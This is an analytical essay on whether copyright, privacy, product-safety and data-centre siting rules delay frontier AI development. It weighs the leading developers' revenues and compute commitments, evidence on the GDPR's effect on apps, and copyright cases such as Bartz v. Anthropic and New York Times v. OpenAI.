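# Do rules against present AI harms slow frontier AI development?

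## What would count as slowing frontier AI development?

Frontier AI development is the research, training and release of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions in science or law, and carry out increasingly long computer tasks on their own. A small group of companies leads it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

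These companies face a growing body of present-harm rules, meaning laws, court rulings and permit decisions aimed at harm that is already occurring rather than at the pace of AI. Authors and newspapers sue them for copying books and articles. Regulators ask how they use personal data. Plaintiffs bring injury claims linking chatbots to self-harm, and towns object to data centres that pollute the air or push up electricity bills.

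Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Present-harm rules do not target that risk, but they may have side effects. Some people who fear a catastrophe hope that lawsuits and building limits will also hold back the most capable models. Others expect the leading developers to pay and carry on. They disagree about how much these rules delay more capable models, if at all.

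### What a developer needs

To build a frontier model and earn money from it, a developer needs compute, data, researchers, money and permission to sell.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run a model. In pre-training, the stage that gives a model its general knowledge, developers show it billions or trillions of examples. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training examples generated by software. Developers also need chips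 to answer customers' requests, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. A developer that loses a tenth of its chips can therefore serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments instead of shrinking its next training run by a tenth. Each choice has a different effect on the date of the next model.

Data is the text, code, images and audio that a model learns from. Developers collect much of it from the internet. Researchers choose the methods, design the experiments and refine the model after pre-training. Money buys the other inputs. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for compute that served customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so the company had to find more than half of what it spent elsewhere. Permission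 to sell is the legal freedom to offer a model to customers in a given country. Sales bring in revenue and give investors a reason to fund the next model.

Compute probably matters most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, with modest contributions from better algorithms and proprietary techniques. Better algorithms could still partly offset a chip shortage, because they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which cites that figure, points out that some of these improvements take a lot of compute to develop, so a shortage may slow algorithmic progress too.

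*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that how much a shortage of one input slows development depends on how well other inputs can replace it. For example, synthetic data may replace some human text. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists the constraints that remain after a developer has raised the capital, which is nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Power and cooling equipment takes years to arrive, researchers are scarce, and the data must be good enough for training.

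### Which rules touch which inputs

| Kind of rule | Harm it addresses | Input it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying of books, articles, art and music without consent | Data, and money through settlements or licences |
| Privacy | Misuse of personal data | Data, and permission to sell |
| Product safety | Injury to users | Permission to sell, and money through damages |
| Child protection | Harm to minors | Permission to sell to young users |
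| Energy and siting | Pollution, strain on the grid, higher power bills | Compute |

None of the five kinds of rules applies directly to researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as particularly sensitive to policies on computing resources or training data, so copyright, privacy and energy rules affect the next model most directly. Product-safety and child-protection rules mostly apply after a company has turned a model into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters, so a company can add an age check to ChatGPT without changing GPT-5.

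### Costs, withheld inputs and waiting

The mildest effect a rule can have on a developer is an added cost. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action in which the judge found the company liable for piracy but did not hold that training infringes copyright. A developer absorbs a rule when it pays or changes a product without slowing its next model.

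A rule can also deny developers an input they need. A court might forbid training on unlicensed works, or a county might refuse permission for a data centre. This limits a developer only if it cannot buy or replace the input in time. A company with another site ready can build there instead, but a licence fee can be high enough to have the same effect as a ban.

Officials can also delay a data centre by making its builder wait. A moratorium temporarily halts new data-centre approvals or construction in one area. A permit freeze is narrower, because a state agency stops issuing just one approval that a project needs, such as an air permit or a grid connection. In both cases the builder cannot proceed until officials act, so the longer they take, the later the data centre is finished.

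In copyright law, by contrast, developers train first and courts decide afterwards. In *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. One of them, the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, had passed 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 with no end near in the trial court. Wilf-Townsend thinks the slowness favours the developers, since a judge will find it harder to rule against a practice once a large part of the economy depends on it. A long legal process is therefore evidence of a delay to AI only if the developer has to stop work while it lasts.

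### What counts as a delay

"Slowing AI" can mean several things. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes reducing the general speed of progress, shifting effort away from more dangerous kinds of work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Copyright judges and zoning boards do not sort models by how dangerous they are, so rules against present harms could at most be expected to reduce the general speed. That effect can be measured by how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the rule.

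Nobody can observe how development would have gone without the rule, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could be a training run that was cancelled, shrunk or postponed, a delayed model release, or slower growth in compute than there would otherwise have been. If none of these happened, the rule has not slowed frontier development, however much it cost. Outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, and a postponed run may never become public. Growth in compute is easier to follow. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in gigawatts, went from about 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing power grew faster than that, about 17-fold over the two years according to Epoch AI's estimate.

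That pace may not last even without new government rules. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore expand their compute faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share, but after that their growth depends on total compute production. In 2025 Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, enough to delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes more optimistically that developers can probably overcome limits on data, power and money until 2030.

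The choice between these baselines affects how much of any slowdown can be attributed to a rule. Refusing developers a building site could delay them by months in a year when sites with power are scarce, but may hardly delay them at all in a year when chips are the scarce item.

A model can also be finished on time but reach customers late. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Export controls are not present-harm rules, but the same distinction applies, because the government delayed access to models that had already been developed. A late release in one country is even weaker evidence that development slowed. Lost sales might leave less money for the next model, but that would need separate evidence.

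Delaying one company does not necessarily delay the frontier, because any of the leading companies can advance it. A rule that stops one developer while its rivals continue delays the frontier only if that developer was ahead, and by no more than its lead. Computing capacity can also move between companies, as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may be necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

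The last distinction is between a one-off delay and a lower growth rate. If compute grows fourfold a year, a three-month halt followed by growth at the old rate delays every later level of compute by three months, or less if the developer catches up. If rules instead cut growth to threefold a year, a 16-fold increase takes about two and a half years instead of two, and a 256-fold increase takes about five years instead of four. The delay keeps growing for as long as the lower rate lasts, although a delay in compute does not necessarily delay capability by the same amount.

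### Why the size of the effect matters

If rules against present harms slow frontier development substantially, people campaigning against catastrophe who turn to these narrower goals would still gain time, which many of them want. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its essay *AI 2027*, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. A copyright ruling or a limit on data centres might provide some of the same time without any agreement about superintelligence, and authors and local residents already have their own reasons to fight for such measures.

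If the effect is small, writers may receive royalties, residents may breathe cleaner air and teenagers may face age checks, while the next model is still released on schedule. The rules would bring real gains to the people who sought them, but the campaign would have used its limited money, staff and political goodwill without reducing the danger it was set up to reduce.

People who expect a large effect can point out that much of the industry rests on unsettled law. Wilf-Townsend hopes courts will find that training qualifies as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, and doubts that the present method of training on huge collections of text would remain feasible if they do not. The Foundation for American Innovation, which opposes copyright limits on training, predicts that an adverse ruling could have a "massive chilling effect" on AI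 development and investment. It has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also names tight regulation among the most credible reasons current trends might not continue. More generally, Grace thinks that people worried about AI too readily treat a finite obstacle as no obstacle, and dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project.

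The opposite view is that these rules will do little to slow frontier development, because a developer can usually fix the harm a rule addresses without making its models less capable. It can pay authors, license or generate other data, add an age check, or buy cleaner power. Switching from coal to nuclear electricity, for example, doesn't make a model less dangerous. Liability also tends to follow an injury, but a dangerous capability might first appear in the laboratory, before the model has any customers. And developers have so far kept training models through the copyright suits without obvious ill effect. If this view is right, the rules are a business expense, and their effect on the next model depends mainly on how much the leading developers can afford to pay.

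## Can the leading developers afford the rules?

Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. The figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Auditors do not normally fully audit the interim figures in a prospectus, but investors can sue a company over false ones.

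OpenAI is still private, and what outsiders know of its revenue comes mostly from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes its third-quarter figure, equal to $40 billion a year, to an unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, whose unnamed sources put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. The $50 billion figure fits the quarterly revenue better. Comparisons with Anthropic are also rough, because the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

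Both can also spend investors' money. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after a $65 billion funding round in May. In November it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had collected an initial $11 billion by mid-November.

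The large cloud companies, which build much of the capacity that AI developers use, spend more than either. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their forecasts of capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, although some of it is for buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI.

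Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which is a third of its 2025 revenue but only about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The company also expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### The largest fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year, whichever is larger. The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of that revenue for providers of general-purpose models and 7% for prohibited practices such as social scoring.

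A fine of 4% of a year's revenue equals about two weeks of that year's revenue. For a fast-growing company, it equals less than two weeks of current revenue, because the regulator bases the fine on an earlier period when revenue was lower. The table shows each fine in weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, and assumes that the company earns the same amount in the fourth quarter.

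| Ceiling | Fine in 2026, on 2025 revenue | Fine in 2027, on 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI Act, general-purpose models) | $138 million, or 0.1 weeks | $1.5 billion, or 1.2 weeks |
| 4% (GDPR) | $184 million, or 0.14 weeks | $2.0 billion, or 1.6 weeks |
| 7% (AI Act, prohibited practices) | $321 million, or 0.25 weeks | $3.5 billion, or 2.7 weeks |

Even the largest of these is only slightly more than a month's payment to SpaceXAI. A regulator could fine a company more than once, but most GDPR fines have been far below the ceiling. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 1,054 fines that European authorities had imposed by April 2022, worth a little over €1.6 billion in total. The average fine was about €1.5 million, although one against WhatsApp was €225 million.

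The maximum fines are higher for Google because they are based on its revenue from search advertising as well as from AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, now brings in revenue at a rate of half a trillion dollars a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. At that rate, the maximum GDPR fine would be about $20 billion. A fine that large would be extraordinary, but it would not be trivial, since it would equal a tenth of what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026.

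### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Someone has to read the law, write the policies and keep the records, whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this work costs $10 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in sales would spend half its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would take in that much in a little over an hour.

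The GDPR's maximum fines are also larger relative to revenue for small firms. The cap for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with less than €500 million in revenue, €20 million is the higher figure, so a firm with €10 million in annual revenue could in principle owe two years' revenue.

Janßen and colleagues use similar reasoning in their model of the app market. A developer guesses how much revenue an app will bring and builds it only if the guess exceeds the fixed cost of development. A privacy law raises that cost. It also lowers the expected revenue, since developers need users' consent to use personal data for targeted advertising. As a result, developers don't build some apps that they would have built without the law.

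The owner of an app already on sale, by contrast, knows what it earns and withdraws it if the remaining revenue would not cover the cost of complying with the law. An app with millions of users easily earns enough to stay on sale, but one with a few hundred may not. The model therefore predicts a burst of withdrawals when the law takes effect, fewer new apps afterwards, and more users for each app that developers still launch.

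### What the GDPR did to competition

The authors tested these predictions on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Apps launched after that were used more on average. But the law also seems to have prevented some successful apps, because the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The authors estimate that the lower rate of entry would reduce app use and revenue by 30.6% in the long run.

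Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, dispute that the GDPR caused the decline in apps on Google Play. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, whose developers faced the same law, saw no comparable drop. Google had also tightened its review of new apps, which could explain part of the fall in their number.

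The one-third figure looks too high given this criticism. But the GDPR probably did drive out some apps, and Kollnig and Binns accept that it might have. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These developers were describing their own decisions, so Google's clean-up cannot easily explain their answers.

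Investors may have become more cautious too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that technology ventures in the EU raised less money, relative to those in the United States, after the law took effect.

Market leaders did better. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside vendors for services such as advertising after the GDPR, and that concentration in the vendor market (the degree to which a few firms dominate it) rose by 17%. Facebook and Google were among the main beneficiaries, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Janßen and colleagues note that the cutback was temporary, so the leaders' gain may have been too. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), which Kollnig co-wrote, found little change in the tracking of users across apps on the UK Play Store, where Google and Facebook remained dominant.

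This is decent evidence that a large company can absorb a rule that hurts its smaller competitors, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Many apps earn their money from advertising that uses personal data, whereas Anthropic gets 80% of its revenue from customers who pay by usage (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Apps are also cheap to launch, while frontier development requires billions of dollars for chips, so compliance costs are unlikely to be what keeps a newcomer out.

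Most small AI companies that closed because of a new rule would not have been training frontier models. Their closure could help the leading developers by freeing up engineers and customers, or hurt them, because many small companies pay to build products on the leaders' models. The GDPR studies can't settle which effect is larger, because they measured the number of apps, the money raised and each vendor's market share, but not how quickly Google or Facebook improved their technology.

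### Where money does not help

A developer that has paid a fine is free to continue, provided that it stops breaking the law. Payment alone does not release it from an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. The developer may be able to pay whoever brought the case to settle, but they can demand a sum well above the harm they suffered, and a regulator may refuse to settle for any amount.

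An order to destroy a model would be harsher, because the developer would lose something it had already built. It might be able to afford the computing for a replacement, since final training runs took only a small share of OpenAI's research compute. But a new run would take time and occupy chips reserved for the next model. If the court objected to the training data, the developer would also have to assemble a lawful dataset before starting.

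Uncapped damages also pose a problem because insurance may not fully cover them. Companies usually insure against rare, large losses. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to provide adequate cover for a catastrophic AI incident. Some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators of its models already expose it to uncapped liability for certain claims. The insurance warning is about disasters, though, and a suit over an injury to one user is a much smaller risk unless thousands of users bring similar claims.

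Permits matter most where developers already have more money than they can spend on computing capacity. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic has at times wanted more computing resources than cloud providers would supply, and its contracts do not guarantee delivery on its preferred schedule. A permit freeze could hurt such a company more than a fine of several billion dollars, because it would withhold computing capacity, which is already scarce.

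Staff time is harder to measure. In the German survey, 85% of app developers named administrative burdens as a challenge of complying with the GDPR, while 48% named additional costs. A frontier developer can hire more lawyers, but only its own engineers may know where a dataset came from or why a safeguard failed. In October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Answering will take some people away from other work, but there is no public information on whether they include the researchers needed for the next model.

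### Are loss-making developers more fragile than they look?

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford if its costs are higher. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on reports of a presentation to investors.

Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half of 2026 and $567 million in the third quarter. Its total loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, which used no cash. Those values changed mainly because the company had become more valuable.

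Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious weakness. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those payments come to roughly $100 billion a year, while its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of seven large computing contracts in the first version of the prospectus. Many of its customers, by contrast, have made no long-term commitment and can leave. If Anthropic fails to meet some of its obligations, it could also default on other agreements and lose access to resources it needs.

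NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in the same filing that slower-than-expected growth could leave the company short of cash. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that a shortage is likely. A rule that cut Anthropic's sales seems more dangerous to it than a fine. A $2 billion fine would take about 1% of the more than $200 billion it has in reserve after its share sale. Losing a fifth of its sales would cost it nearly $14 billion in a year, and might also frighten the investors expected to fund its growth.

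Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing financial details, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Yet a few weeks later the company sold its shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. OpenAI's investors cover an operating loss every two weeks that is about as large as the maximum GDPR fine would be on its annualized third-quarter revenue.

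The claim that the developers are fragile is therefore right about lost sales and mostly wrong about fines. Because Anthropic must pay for most of its reserved computing capacity, used or not, it would have reason to cut other spending before training. If it defaulted, the owners of the chips could rent them to a competitor.

A general loss of confidence would be harder to escape, because the cloud companies have less spare cash than they did. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in, according to a Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $163 billion more than they take in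 during 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A ruling that made lenders doubt the whole industry could raise the cost of borrowing that money for every leading developer's suppliers at once.

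## Does copyright law withhold training data or only put a price on it?

Copyright gives the owner of a book, article, song or photograph the right to decide who may copy it. AI developers have copied millions of such works, mostly without asking. American courts have so far only made the leading developers pay for this copying, but the largest case is still undecided, and a court in Munich has gone further than requiring payment.

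### Where a developer can infringe

A developer can infringe copyright when acquiring a work, when training a model on it, and when the model reproduces the work for a user.

Downloading a pirated book makes an unauthorised copy before any training begins. Training involves more copying, because the developer's software has to store the text, cut it into short pieces called tokens and run them through the model. In the US, training on copyrighted text needs permission unless it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

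A finished model can also infringe copyright, by reproducing a song lyric or summarising an article it has fetched from the web. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) describes publishers' suits against the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity over such summaries. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI and Microsoft because the summaries differed from the articles in style, length and structure. Claims about output threaten frontier development least, since a developer can block an answer or stop fetching from a website without retraining its model.

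A US court can award damages, which put a price on the data, or issue an injunction against further infringement, which withholds it. It can also order the destruction of infringing copies. An owner who wins does not automatically get an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the owner has to show that money would not make up for the harm and that an injunction would not hurt the public interest. A publisher that already sells licences to AI companies will struggle to argue that money would not make up for the harm.

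### What the damages could add up to

US law lets a copyright owner claim a sum for each work without proving any loss. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) gives the usual range as $750 to $30,000, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. The total grows with the number of works, so a company that copies whole libraries faces enormous claims.

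| Case | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (settled) | 482,460 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| *New York Times* and other publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The publishers themselves counted the 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Even if Microsoft paid nothing, the bill at the lowest rate would equal about ten weeks of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. At $30,000 a work, it would equal eight years of revenue.

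The higher totals are unlikely. Owners can claim these sums only for works they registered in time, and the law treats a collection as a single work, so a court might count a newspaper issue once instead of counting each article. The Constitution may also limit awards. When Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's settlement with authors, she quoted an earlier warning that a multibillion-dollar award to a large class could raise a due-process problem (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). But no defendant can be sure of a lower figure, so even a company with a good fair-use argument has reason to settle.

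### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, court documents showed that the company had downloaded more than 7 million books from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training of its model Claude, its scans of purchased books, and its pirated copies. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reproduces the judge's summary. Alsup found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with searchable digital ones. But he found that the company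 had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Alsup acknowledged that Anthropic did not need any particular book but thought that training reasonably required a large quantity of good writing. This weakens any single author's bargaining position, since a developer would hardly miss one novel, though it would notice if every novelist refused.

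Alsup left open whether a developer infringes by downloading a pirated copy, training on it at once and then discarding it. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that this is infringement. But he did not rest his decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. Copyright owners disliked the rest of the ruling, and Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup gave too little attention to the harm to the market for books. His view of training does not bind other judges.

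The piracy finding alone exposed Anthropic to potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars at a trial scheduled for December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. That estimate assumes more works than the settlement eventually covered, since the maximum damages for 482,460 works would be $72.4 billion. The settlement covered far fewer works than the 7 million files because many files were duplicates or were not books, and many of the books had never been registered with the Copyright Office, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright lawsuit*.

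Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 a work before lawyers' fees and costs. The amount per work is four times the usual statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Judge Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works.

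The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate sites, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it is legally required to preserve them. Anthropic keeps its models and the books it scanned. It stated in the agreement that no commercially released language model had been trained on any part of the pirated collections. One author asked the court to have Anthropic's models deleted, and another wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín rejected both requests as beyond the scope of the settlement.

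The settlement does not license any future use. Authors gave up claims over Anthropic's copying and training up to 25 August 2025, but they can still sue over what its models write. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that some authors and publishers who left the settlement are suing separately, and that music publishers want $3 billion in another case.

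The settlement was a serious expense when Anthropic signed it. By Wilf-Townsend's figures, the company's annual revenue rate rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025, so the settlement equalled between two and four and a half months of revenue. At Anthropic's late-2026 pace, it equalled about eight days. The company arranged to pay in four instalments over two years, but the later ones fall due sooner if it raises enough money, and its November share sale was large enough to trigger this. The last instalment, $450 million, is less than three days' revenue.

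Alsup's ruling also gave developers a cheaper way to obtain books. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, Anthropic could replace all 7 million files for $140 million, less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It would need fewer books in practice because some of the files are duplicates. The case made Anthropic pay heavily for how it had acquired its books, but the company lost access to hardly any of them.

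### Rulings that point other ways

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that he found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that "market dilution" could defeat the defence in a better-prepared case. Market dilution occurs when a model floods the market with competing works. For example, a model trained on romance novels might write thousands of new ones without copying any particular book, and readers might then buy fewer novels by human authors. If courts accept this theory, copyright owners will not have to show that a model reproduces their text, but they will have to prove lost sales, which is easier for romance novels than for old forum posts.

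The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw content. Ross then obtained about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, who had based the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for judicial opinions. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use.

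The judges reasoned that Ross had used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw and could have trained on the judicial opinions, which are free. Ross's lawyer had warned them that the lower court's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, hearing transcript, 2026). The judges evidently disagreed, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports. The court distinguished Ross's tool, which only found existing passages, from models that write new text.

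Frontier developers have more reason to worry about what the court said on licensing. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court counted harm to a developing market for headnotes used as AI training data. If other courts follow, every licence a developer buys will help copyright owners show that unlicensed copying costs them a sale. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* cautions that this argument may not work against a highly transformative model. If the use is fair, developers don't need a licence, so owners lose no sale.

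Ross shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The case shows that a copyright owner can withhold data from a competitor and that litigation can put a small company out of business. However, Ross was far from the AI frontier and had a free substitute for the headnotes.

*New York Times v. OpenAI* is the most important case for frontier training. Judge Stein has yet to decide whether training on news articles is fair use, and may do so without a trial. In September the US Justice Department backed OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The publishers have asked Stein to reject the fair use defence, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

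News publishers have some strong evidence that chatbots draw readers away from their work. The head of ChatGPT wrote in an internal document that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period" for publishers' work, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. Microsoft found that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the *Times* and the *Daily News* 83–93% less often than users of its ordinary search engine. Some lawyers think such admissions defeat the fair-use defence, while others think they are damaging but not decisive. Much of this harm comes from chatbots answering questions about the news, so OpenAI could reduce it by changing its product.

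The *Times* originally asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. Its spokesman now says that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for the content they use, which sounds more like willingness to negotiate. The courts are probably years away from a final answer. National Law Review found no case pending in any federal appeals court on whether training generative AI infringes copyright, and the trial in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists, isn't due until April 2027.

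European courts have disagreed about whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, therefore contained unlawful copies. It ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages. OpenAI could appeal.

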